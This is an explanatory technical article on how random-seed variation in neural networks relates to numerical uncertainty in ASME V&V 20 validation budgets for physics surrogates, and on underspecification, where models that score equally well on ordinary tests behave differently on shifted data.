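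The figure of 0.033 points does not measure how reliable a single prediction is. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the runs classified one particular test image correctly. The networks make mistakes at almost the same rate but on different images. Similarly, ten surrogates for the drag of a car could all have an average error of 3% and still give widely different values for one particular car. The engineer has to calculate the spread of the predicted drag for that car, because the spread of the average error would be far too small. The average error is also a poor guide to how much seeds differ on inputs unlike the training data.

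### From classifiers to physics models

These measurements all come from classifiers and language models. For a model that predicts a number, the mean squared difference between two runs is $2\sigma^2$, while the mean squared error is the squared shared error plus $\sigma^2$. The two are equal only if the shared error is as large as the spread, and there is no general reason to expect that. In the five-surrogate example, two runs typically differ by about 0.002, a tenth of the actual error.

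Jakeman and colleagues recommend varying the random seed and the initial guess in both code verification and solution verification, and they note that the computing platform can also change the result. They also recommend retraining on different samples of the data. This reveals part of the sampling error shared across seeds, but not the errors common to all the samples.

How an engineer can look for the shared error depends on the model. A PINN has a residual, and where the stability constant is known, the residual gives a bound on the whole error of each run, including the part that all the runs share. This makes the bound useful alongside the seed spread. Averaging many PINNs without checking their residuals could produce a smoother solution that is still wrong.

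Learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and are usually trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. Developers often train several potentials with different seeds and run new quantum calculations for the arrangements of atoms on which the predicted forces differ most. This is a sound use of the spread, because a large difference means that at least one potential is wrong. But the potentials may agree on an arrangement that they all get wrong, and this method will never select it. The potentials also share any error in the quantum calculations used to train them.

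Climate emulators imitate a climate simulation using much less computation. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two forecasts from slightly different starting states drift apart even if the same network makes both. Engineers can isolate the effect of the seed by starting every network from the same state, or by comparing long-term averages over many starting states. If the original simulation is too warm in some region, emulators that learn it well will be too warm there too, whatever their seeds, so the spread between seeds does not measure this error.

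## Seed spread as numerical uncertainty in a validation budget

When engineers compare a conventional solver's results with a measurement, they get the numerical error from a grid study. For a surrogate, the seed spread is the easiest substitute to obtain. Whether it is a legitimate substitute depends on how the validation procedure uses the number.

### Comparison error and validation uncertainty

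ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) sets out the procedure. According to *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (Hills, 2010), it applies to one specified variable at one specified validation point, with the simulation run under the conditions of the experiment. The comparison error is $E=S-D$, where $S$ is the simulated value and $D$ is the measured value.

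The simulation contains a model error $\delta_{\text{model}}$, which comes from the equations themselves. It also contains a numerical error and an input error, the latter from inaccurate values for things like material properties. The measurement has an error $\delta_D$. The true value cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$E=\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{num}}+\delta_{\text{input}}-\delta_D.$$

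The engineer wants $\delta_{\text{model}}$ but knows only $E$. V&V 20 therefore assigns each of the other three errors a standard uncertainty, which is an estimated standard deviation. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the validation uncertainty is

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2},\qquad E-k\,u_{\text{val}}\le\delta_{\text{model}}\le E+k\,u_{\text{val}}.$$

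With $k=2$, the interval has about 95% confidence if the combined error is normally distributed. It estimates the model error and, as Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, is not a pass/fail test. Whether that error is acceptable is a separate decision.

In a teaching example about a projectile, ASME (2026) compares a predicted range of 86.61 metres with a measured range of 80.26 metres, so the comparison error $E$ is 6.35 metres. The numerical and input uncertainties combine to 6.52 metres and the measurement uncertainty is 2.01 metres, giving a validation uncertainty of 6.8 metres and a 95% interval for the model error from −7.3 to 20.0 metres. The predicted range is too long, but because the interval includes zero, the comparison can't establish that the equations caused the discrepancy.

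The GCI is meant as a 95% band, so the engineer again assumes a normal distribution and divides the GCI by 2 to get $u_{\text{num}}$. In the first grid example, the estimated error was 0.020 in a known direction and the GCI was 0.025, so $u_{\text{num}}$ would be 0.0125. This procedure turns an error with a definite sign into a symmetric uncertainty. ASME notes in the projectile example that combining error with uncertainty is typical but not strictly correct. The practice does little harm as long as the full band is wide enough to contain the error.

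### The case for the seed spread

Changing the seed, which has no physical meaning, alters the surrogate's answer but not the equations behind the training data, so the difference in answers can't be model error. An engineer can measure this difference by retraining with different seeds. V&V 20 takes its concepts from experimental uncertainty analysis, where the standard deviation of repeated readings is routinely treated as evidence of uncertainty.

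Leaving the effect out would also distort the result, because the model error is what remains of $E$ after the engineer accounts for everything else. Suppose a measured temperature is 100.0 °C, and two seeds give surrogates that predict 102.5 °C and 103.5 °C. Without a seed term, switching from the first seed to the second raises the apparent model error from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, even though the equations are the same.

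Treating seed spread as numerical uncertainty has something of a precedent. ASME lists statistical sampling errors among the numerical errors that solution verification assesses. A Monte Carlo solver, which averages over random paths, also has a seed, and engineers treat the scatter in its results as numerical uncertainty.

Averaging many trained networks does not remove the error they share, which can be any size, whereas the average of many unbiased Monte Carlo runs approaches the exact solution of the equations.

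### Where the argument falls short

Repeating a run with different seeds can't measure an error that every run shares. A thermometer that reads two degrees high will do so every time, so experimenters add a separate uncertainty for calibration to the scatter of the readings. A budget that contains only the seed spread has no such term for the errors that runs share.

Different seeds can share a fault that the spread in their results does not reveal. An experiment in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) ran a stiff coupled simulation with a surrogate in the loop until it crashed. With a surrogate trained on the two innermost, densest cells, the runs for five seeds lasted 70, 73, 75, 89 and 102 steps. All five crashed in the outer, low-density region, which was absent from the surrogate's training data.

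If the numerical term contains only the seed spread, any training error that the seeds share stays in $E$ and the engineer attributes it to the equations, which is the mistake the seed term was supposed to prevent.

Like the seed, the network's width, the learning rate and the number of training steps have no physical meaning, so by the same reasoning their effects also belong in the numerical term. Some training choices matter more than the seed. When the surrogate in the crash experiment learned from 128 cells across the whole domain, it lasted only 13 to 29 steps, and even its best seed did worse than the worst seed of the narrow version. Doubling the network's width, on the other hand, looked harmful with a single seed, but the difference turned out to be seed noise. The seed spread is therefore useful for judging the effect of a tuning choice, but it doesn't include that effect. The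 engineer can't simply add a standard deviation over tuning choices, because there is no agreed distribution from which to draw a learning rate.

Sandia National Laboratories describes V&V 20 as mainly concerned with deterministic systems and with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a fixed value. This weakens another objection to counting seed spread as numerical uncertainty. The deployed network is one fixed draw, so its deviation from the average over seeds is a fixed number, but the discretization error on a particular grid is fixed too. However, an engineer who has trained twenty networks to measure the spread can also estimate how far the deployed one is from their average and correct for it. Engineers also often deploy the network with the best validation score, which is not a random draw from the runs.

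Finally, the seed spread has no known order of decrease, so no factor like the $r^p-1$ of a grid study can convert it into an estimated distance from the exact answer. Longer training might make the networks agree more closely without making them more accurate, and the validation interval would then shrink around the wrong value.

The seed spread therefore deserves a place in the numerical term when no other entry covers it, but only as one component.

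### A budget with a shared training error

Suppose a surrogate predicts a temperature of 103.0 °C and the measured value is 100.0, so $E=3.0$. The experimental and input uncertainties are 1.0 each and the seed spread is 0.5. If the seed spread is the whole numerical term, then

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{0.5^2+1.0^2+1.0^2}=1.5.$$

The 95% interval for the model error runs from 0.0 to 6.0. Zero is at the edge, so the engineer would probably conclude that the equations predict too high a temperature. The seed spread has little influence on this conclusion, since $u_{\text{val}}$ would be 1.4 without it.

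Now suppose the engineer averages many seeds and finds that the average still differs from held-out simulations by 2.5 degrees, root mean square. Entered as a further uncertainty, this shared training error gives

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{0.5^2+2.5^2+1.0^2+1.0^2}=2.9.$$

The interval now runs from −2.8 to 8.8. The comparison error is hardly larger than its uncertainty, and because the interval includes zero, the engineer can't tell in which direction the equations are wrong.

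An engineer who knows the sign of the shared error should subtract it instead. The most direct way to find the error is to run the parent simulation, which supplied the training data, at the validation point. If the simulation gives 100.5, the surrogate is 2.5 too high. This difference includes both the shared error and the deployed network's own deviation, so the simulation's discretization error replaces the seed spread in the budget. A GCI of 1.0 contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.5.

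| Treatment of the training error | $E$ | $u_{\text{val}}$ | 95% interval for model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, seed spread only | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| Entered as an uncertainty of 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −2.8 to 8.8 |
| Subtracted, surrogate 2.5 too high | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 to 3.5 |
| Subtracted, surrogate 2.5 too low | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 to 8.5 |

If the surrogate was too high, almost the whole discrepancy came from training and there is no evidence against the equations. If it was too low, the training error was hiding a model error of probably more than 2.5 degrees. Root-mean-square and absolute errors discard the sign that distinguishes these cases, so engineers should keep the signed errors from their tests.

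Subtracting the error amounts to validating the parent simulation, which is appropriate if the question is whether the simulation's equations are correct. The surrogate's predictions will still be 2.5 degrees off unless its users apply the same correction to them, and a correction found at one validation point may not hold at another.

### Other entries for the numerical term

The engineer can't always run the parent simulation at the validation point. The numerical error of a surrogate still splits into two parts that are possible to estimate separately:

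$$\delta_{\text{num}}=(\text{surrogate}-\text{simulation})+(\text{simulation}-\text{exact solution of the equations}).$$

Held-out simulations under similar conditions give an estimate for the first bracket, and the GCI covers the second. Suppose the deployed network's signed errors on the held-out cases average +2.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Their root mean square is again 2.5, but the engineer can now subtract the average error, which reduces $E$ to 0.7. The numerical term becomes $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.5^2}=1.1$. With the experimental and input terms, $u_{\text{val}}$ is 1.8 and the interval runs from −2.9 to 4.3, much narrower than when all 2.5 degrees were treated as uncertainty. This is the best general-purpose entry for a surrogate trained on simulations, but it assumes that the held-out cases resemble the validation point.

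A certified bound, where the equations allow one, doesn't need that assumption, but it is a limit and not a standard deviation. If a certificate guarantees an error of at most 2.5, the safer choice is to add the full 2.5 to the 95% band from the other two terms, which gives $\pm(2.8+2.5)=\pm5.3$. A loose certificate can make this interval too wide to be informative. An engineer could instead assume that every value within the limit is equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of $2.5/\sqrt3=1.4$, but would then lose the guarantee.

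Replacing the single network with an ensemble mean reduces only the random part of the error. If ten networks average 103.0, the seed term falls from 0.5 to $0.5/\sqrt{10}=0.16$ and the interval shrinks to 0.2–5.8. The interval now excludes zero, so the case against the equations looks stronger, but the training error of 2.5 degrees remains. In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that deep ensembles were overconfident in some regions. Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on during prediction, was underconfident on the same problem, so the estimated uncertainty depends on which method the engineer chooses.

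It is easy to count the same error twice when a budget has several possible entries. The deployed network's measured error already includes the effect of its seed, as does a certified bound, so neither needs a separate seed term. A certified bound on the distance to the exact solution also makes the parent simulation's GCI redundant. If the engineer tests the surrogate against extrapolated values instead of fine-grid ones, the measured error includes most of the discretization error, and adding the full GCI would count it again. Engineers often estimate input uncertainty by running the surrogate on many sampled inputs. If they use a different ensemble member for each sample, the estimate also includes the seed spread.

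When one network makes the predictions at several validation points, its seed can shift all of them together. If the seed shifts every prediction by 0.5, averaging ten comparison errors still leaves a shift of 0.5. Treating the ten deviations as independent would understate it as 0.16. A companion standard, VVUQ 20.1, combines many validation points and, according to ASME (2026), can handle uncertainties that the points share.

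### Standards and published practice

No known standard or published study uses only the spread between seeds as the numerical uncertainty in a V&V 20 budget. ASME's March 2026 list of its standards for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification includes none on machine learning. Its VVUQ 70 subcommittee, which works on the subject, has turned to a framework for assessing the credibility of machine-learned models that predict physical values. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlines it in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Assessors start from axioms that must be true of a credible model and judge whether the evidence for each is reasonable. The framework treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones. Kaizer's abstract contains no rule for training seeds.

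Researchers who repeat their training often report only test scores, which don't give the uncertainty in one variable at one point. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), the average absolute error over 1,100 accident scenarios had a standard deviation of only about 4% across four seeds. But the number of scenarios in which the surrogate did worse than a constant equal to the scenario's average ranged from 30 to 53.

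The closest published precedent is Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*. They trained a network to predict the lift and drag of a standard wing section, the NACA 0012, from conventional flow simulations, and compared the predictions with wind-tunnel measurements. They added a separate surrogate term to the V&V 20 formula:

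$$U_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2+U_{\text{input}}^2+U_D^2+U_{\text{surr}}^2}.$$

The capital letters stand for uncertainties at 95% confidence. The numerical term is the GCI of the parent simulation. Kirsch and colleagues limited the observed order to between 0.5 and 2 so that an implausibly high order could not shrink the band. They also raised the safety factor from 1.25 to 3 whenever the observed order differed from the theoretical order by at least 10%. In their conference slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024), they report using the surrogate's run-to-run variability to estimate numerical uncertainty. The total is the same whether that variability has its own term or is included in $U_{\text{num}}$.

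Kirsch and colleagues trained the network 100 times and held out a different random tenth of the data each time, so the spread also reflects which examples the network saw. That makes it somewhat better than a pure seed spread, since it includes part of the sampling error. Each angle of attack had three to seven predictions, and the surrogate term was the largest of these minus their average. For normally distributed predictions, this difference averages only 0.85 to 1.35 standard deviations, while a 95% band for a single network needs about two. It also tends to grow with the number of runs. But they used the average prediction at each angle, and a band this wide is enough for the random error of an average over five runs.

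In their results, the comparison error was generally larger than the validation uncertainty, which they took as a sign of real model error. They left out input uncertainty, which they acknowledge could be significant. The run-to-run term alone could not rule out a shared training error as the cause. A direct comparison with the parent simulation provides better evidence. As the angle of attack changed, the surrogate's comparison error closely followed the simulation's, so most of it came from the simulation. In cross-validation, which tests each network on data it has not trained on, the surrogate's lift coefficients had a root-mean-square error of about 0.0006, well below the experimental uncertainty of 0.004.

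They had no simulations at a Reynolds number of 4 million, so they interpolated the GCI from neighbouring cases and relied on the run-to-run term for the surrogate. The predictions there were about as accurate as elsewhere, but confirming this required wind-tunnel data. In a follow-up study, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, the same three researchers fit a regression to the validation error and test its estimates at points they kept out of training. If such a fit proves reliable, engineers could use it to estimate the total error, including its sign, where they have neither a simulation nor a measurement.

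## Underspecification, where equally accurate models behave differently elsewhere

A held-out test measures a model's error on inputs like those in training. Engineers often want answers for other inputs, such as a new wing shape or a faster flow, and two networks with the same test score can disagree badly on those. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the cause underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022).

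A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because arbitrary details like the random seed determine which one the engineer gets.

D'Amour and his team tested for underspecification by retraining models several times with small changes, usually only to the random seed, and checking that the held-out scores nearly matched. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose differences the ordinary test set doesn't show. A stress test can score subgroups of the ordinary test set separately, use a new dataset that differs from the training data in a known way, or alter single inputs and check whether the output changes as it should. If scores vary much more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, and the ordinary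 scores don't predict which models will do well on the stress test, the training procedure leaves an important part of the model's behavior undetermined.

### Related problems

Distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use, and it can hurt every retrained model in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, so any network with the best possible test score has to use it, and all such networks do worse without it. When the problem is underspecification, by contrast, some of the equally accurate networks would have coped with the shift.

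An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones, so testing on held-out examples reveals the problem. This test doesn't reveal underspecification, because underspecified models do well on held-out examples too.

Parameters are unidentifiable if several settings fit the data equally well. This is often harmless. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions.

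Leo Breiman's Rashomon effect (2001) is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) treats it as closely tied to underspecification. The two differ in that underspecification concerns which of these models a particular training procedure can return, and how they behave on other data.

### Early case counts and the size of an epidemic

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues involves no neural network. In a standard epidemic model, $S$ people out of a population of $N$ are still susceptible and $I$ are infected:

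$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

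The peak depends on their product $R_0=\beta D$, the number of people whom one early case infects on average. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives

$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N}=1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

For a population of one million and an early growth rate of 0.1 per day, all of the following pairs fit the early data:

| Days infectious, $D$ | Transmission rate, $\beta$ | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak |
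|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 153,000 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 14,700 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 4,300 |

D'Amour's team fitted this model by gradient descent to early data that the same model had generated, so the equations were exactly right. The starting value of $D$ still determined the forecast, and fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

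Counting cases more often during the same early weeks would barely help, but later counts would help because the growth rate falls as people become immune. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate is 0.0985 in the first row and 0.089 in the last. Epidemic modellers also use patient data to estimate $D$ and contact patterns to estimate $\beta$.

### Image classifiers on corrupted photographs

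For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photographs with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same set of weights, pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in how the new weights were initialized. They stress-tested the models on strongly corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

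| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

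The standard deviation in accuracy across networks was largest on pixelated images, at 2.4 points. That is too large to be test-set noise, which would account for at most 0.18 points if the networks made independent mistakes on the 50,000 images. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. Choosing the network with the highest ordinary accuracy wouldn't reliably find one that does better on corrupted images, because none of the correlations between the two was distinguishable from zero.

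The effect varies with the type of stress test. Changing the brightness increased ResNet-50's spread only threefold. Pre-training on far more images made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its runs still differed.

### Retinas, skin and hospital records

The evidence from medical models is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was likely by chance, because the new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one. A test that allowed for this still found evidence of a real difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly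 differed on the fifth.

They also trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and scored each skin type separately. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall, but for most of them the small number of images could explain this. Only one of the four types tested had a p-value below 0.05. It was 0.03, and four independent tests would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time by chance. This is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.

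The hospital experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three architectures. Their ordinary scores were all between 34.6 and 36.6 (higher is better). The stress test shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed to diagnose the injury. These changes should have little effect on a model that relies on the patient's physiology, but they greatly affect one that has learned when doctors order tests. Under the stress test, scores fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

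Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour's team also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together in groups, so the team gave each model a different set of representatives, one from each group. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy on people of other backgrounds varied far more. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two populations was only 0.135.

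### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

On the ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a test set containing sentences on which simple shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with this swap, accuracy ranged from 0% to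 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

The shortcut works on most of the training examples, so a model can use it heavily or hardly at all and still score nearly the same on ordinary test examples. The models varied much less on most other parts of HANS, where nearly all followed the shortcuts. On passive sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, none scored above 4%, so here too the spread was small despite a large error.

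D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pre-training seed, fine-tuning each of five pre-trained models 20 times. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about one point, but HANS accuracy varied widely, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.07. The pre-training seed had a separate effect, which they would have missed by varying only the fine-tuning seed.

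BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used a newer model, fine-tuning a Llama with one billion parameters on the same data with five seeds. Its harmfulness score on a set of unsafe requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This resembles the BERT result but doesn't fully replicate it, because the five models were not shown to be equally good at their ordinary task. They may not have been, since Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found that seeds also change the ordinary test scores of fine-tuned language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

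### How it arises without a bug

D'Amour and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a correctly trained model with plenty of data. They analysed a random-feature network with fixed random hidden weights $W$ and trained output weights $\theta$:

$$f_W(x)=\theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx).$$

The quantity to learn is a linear function of $d$ inputs. When the network has at least as many neurons as training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit every example exactly, and the method takes the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution, so optimization error can't be the cause.

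The analysis lets the number of inputs, neurons and examples grow together in fixed proportions. In this limit, two independent draws of $W$ give networks with the same error on ordinary test data, but the networks differ almost as much as two networks with that error can. For any one network, D'Amour's team could find a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly tripled that network's error and left the error of the others almost unchanged.

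This is plausible geometrically, because each network's error grows fastest when the inputs move in a particular direction. If these directions are random, they are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a shift that greatly increases one network's error has little effect on another's. With 80 inputs, the number D'Amour's team used in a numerical check, the typical cosine of the angle between two random directions is 0.11.

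The theorem requires a shift tailored to one network, and a change of camera or flow speed isn't tailored in that way. D'Amour's team argue that something similar happens under natural shifts. The experiments support this for some natural shifts, but the proof doesn't cover any of them.

### No single answer to converge to

A grid study relies on the equations and boundary conditions having only one solution. If they do, a convergent solver approaches that solution as the grid is refined, whatever the initial guess. A training set, by contrast, may not determine a single answer for inputs unlike those it contains.

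Suppose two heaters with powers $p$ and $q$ warm a machine part, and the exact temperature rise is $3p+q$. An engineer trains the surrogate $ap+bq$ on simulations in which both heaters always have the same power. The data determine only that $a+b=4$. Each step of gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference keeps its starting value. The table gives the resulting predictions for $p=1$ and $q=2$, where the exact answer is 5.

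| Starting value of $a-b$ | Final $a$ and $b$ | Error when $p=q$ | Prediction for $p=1$, $q=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 5.0 |

Even a million more simulations with equal powers would not change the four surrogates, but one with unequal powers would settle the question. The spread across seeds depends on how widely the starting values vary. If every seed starts close to zero, all the surrogates predict about 6, and the spread is small even though the predictions are off by 1.

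On the training distribution itself, good models do have to agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives a bound that follows from simple algebra. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the mean squared errors of two models, and let $R^*$ be the lowest possible error in a class that contains their average. Then

$$\text{mean of }(f_1-f_2)^2\le 2\left[(R_1-R^*)+(R_2-R^*)\right].$$

If both models are within 0.0001 of the best possible error, their root-mean-square difference is at most 0.02. But this difference is an average over the training distribution. In a region that contains one input in 10,000, the bound allows a root-mean-square difference of 2, and outside the distribution it allows any difference.

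Physics-informed networks are less prone to underspecification if their problem has a unique solution, because the equations then determine the answer everywhere in the domain. Leaving out a boundary condition would make the problem underspecified again.

When a surrogate is trained on simulations, engineers can also check it outside its training range by running the parent simulation there. A direct test of underspecification would train several surrogates with matching held-out errors and compare their predictions with new simulations at more extreme inputs. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) comes close to this. It retrained several physics emulators on the same simulations with a second seed. On one dataset, the two versions of an emulator had relative errors of 0.00022 and 0.00021 for a single time step, but their errors differed notably when they made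 long predictions from their own outputs. The study used only two seeds, and it made the task harder through repeated prediction rather than new physical conditions.

In the crash experiment in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, surrogates trained with different seeds also behaved differently in use. Of five trained on the densest cells, three correctly kept the central density rising steadily until the simulation stopped, and two did not. The paper does not show that the five had equal held-out error, so poorer training of some surrogates could also explain the difference.

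### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Accuracy on ordinary data often predicts accuracy on shifted data very well, even though equally accurate models can behave so differently. Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted many image classifiers by their accuracy on the two kinds of data, and the points often fell almost exactly on a line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement, like measuring disagreement between seeds, doesn't require correct labels.

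This gives an estimate of accuracy on new, unlabelled data. The engineer measures the agreement between many pairs of networks on ordinary and shifted data, and fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on shifted data})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on ordinary data})+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, straightens the relation. The same $a$ and $b$ then convert a network's ordinary accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the shifted data.

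On a newly collected set of photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, the fit gave $a=0.857$ and $b=-0.205$. For a network with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, these values predict 88.6% accuracy on the new set, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues tested more than 150 networks on most of their datasets. Where the points fell on a line, a refined version of the method was usually off by about two percentage points or less. They give 2% as the limit, but the method's average error was 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction of CIFAR-10. Among the datasets with a strong correlation, only CIFAR-10.2 had significantly different slopes for agreement and accuracy.

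These results are consistent with those of D'Amour's team. Baek and colleagues compared networks whose accuracy ranged from poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a range well even if individual networks are a few points away from it. D'Amour's team compared networks whose ordinary scores were almost identical. Over a range of 0.1 points, the line predicts almost no difference on the new data, so any differences between the networks are mostly scatter around the line.

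The method also fails on some datasets. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from different hospitals, and networks with the same ordinary accuracy differ widely in accuracy at a new hospital. Ordinary accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy at the new hospital, and the method's predictions were off by 5.5 points on average. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, they were off by 5.0 points. But on both datasets, agreement between networks on the ordinary data was also only weakly correlated with their agreement on the new data, which an engineer could have noticed without labels.

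A more dangerous failure occurs when models share mistakes, because their agreement then makes the accuracy estimate too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied lightly fine-tuned copies of a single pre-trained model. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed too much on shifted data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimate's average relative error was 37% for copies that differed in data order and 15% for copies with different random final layers. A user would therefore have to choose the right source of randomness before trusting the estimate.

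Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases of this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same reversal by adding many wrong labels to the training data. Stopping training early, before the networks fitted the wrong labels, prevented the reversal.

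The main results of Baek and colleagues are for classifiers, so an engineer would have to check whether a similar relation holds for surrogates that predict temperatures or forces. That relation would also give only an average, as a test score does.

### Stress tests, constraints and diverse models

Stress tests are the most direct remedy, but each result applies to one trained network, so a retrained copy needs its own tests even if its ordinary score is the same. Passing one stress test is also a poor predictor of passing the others. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between HANS accuracy and accuracy on any other stress test was at most about 0.2.

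The tests therefore have to be based on the intended use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. In the heater example, that test is one simulation with unequal powers. An engineer with several surrogates can choose the simulation by finding the input on which their predictions differ most, as developers of interatomic potentials do.

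Constraints remove some candidates before or during training. When D'Amour's team removed the time stamps from the hospital records, the kidney model did just as well on the ordinary test, because the time of day had been an optional shortcut. Removing it would have lowered the score if it had carried information that the other inputs lacked. For a physics surrogate, constraints can include symmetries and conservation laws, but they help only if they restrict behaviour that the data do not determine. In the heater example, requiring zero temperature rise when both heaters are off would not favour any of the four surrogates.

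Averaging the candidates is less reliable. If the surrogates' starting values of $a-b$ averaged zero, their average prediction would be 6, even though one surrogate in the table is exactly right. D'Amour et al. also warn that an average need not do better on stress tests than one carefully chosen model.

Retraining with new seeds may also find only a small part of the range of possible models. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) searched for models that perform well but differ as much as possible from those already found. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, it found three models whose most important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary runs with different seeds. Performance tends to fall as the search has to avoid more models.

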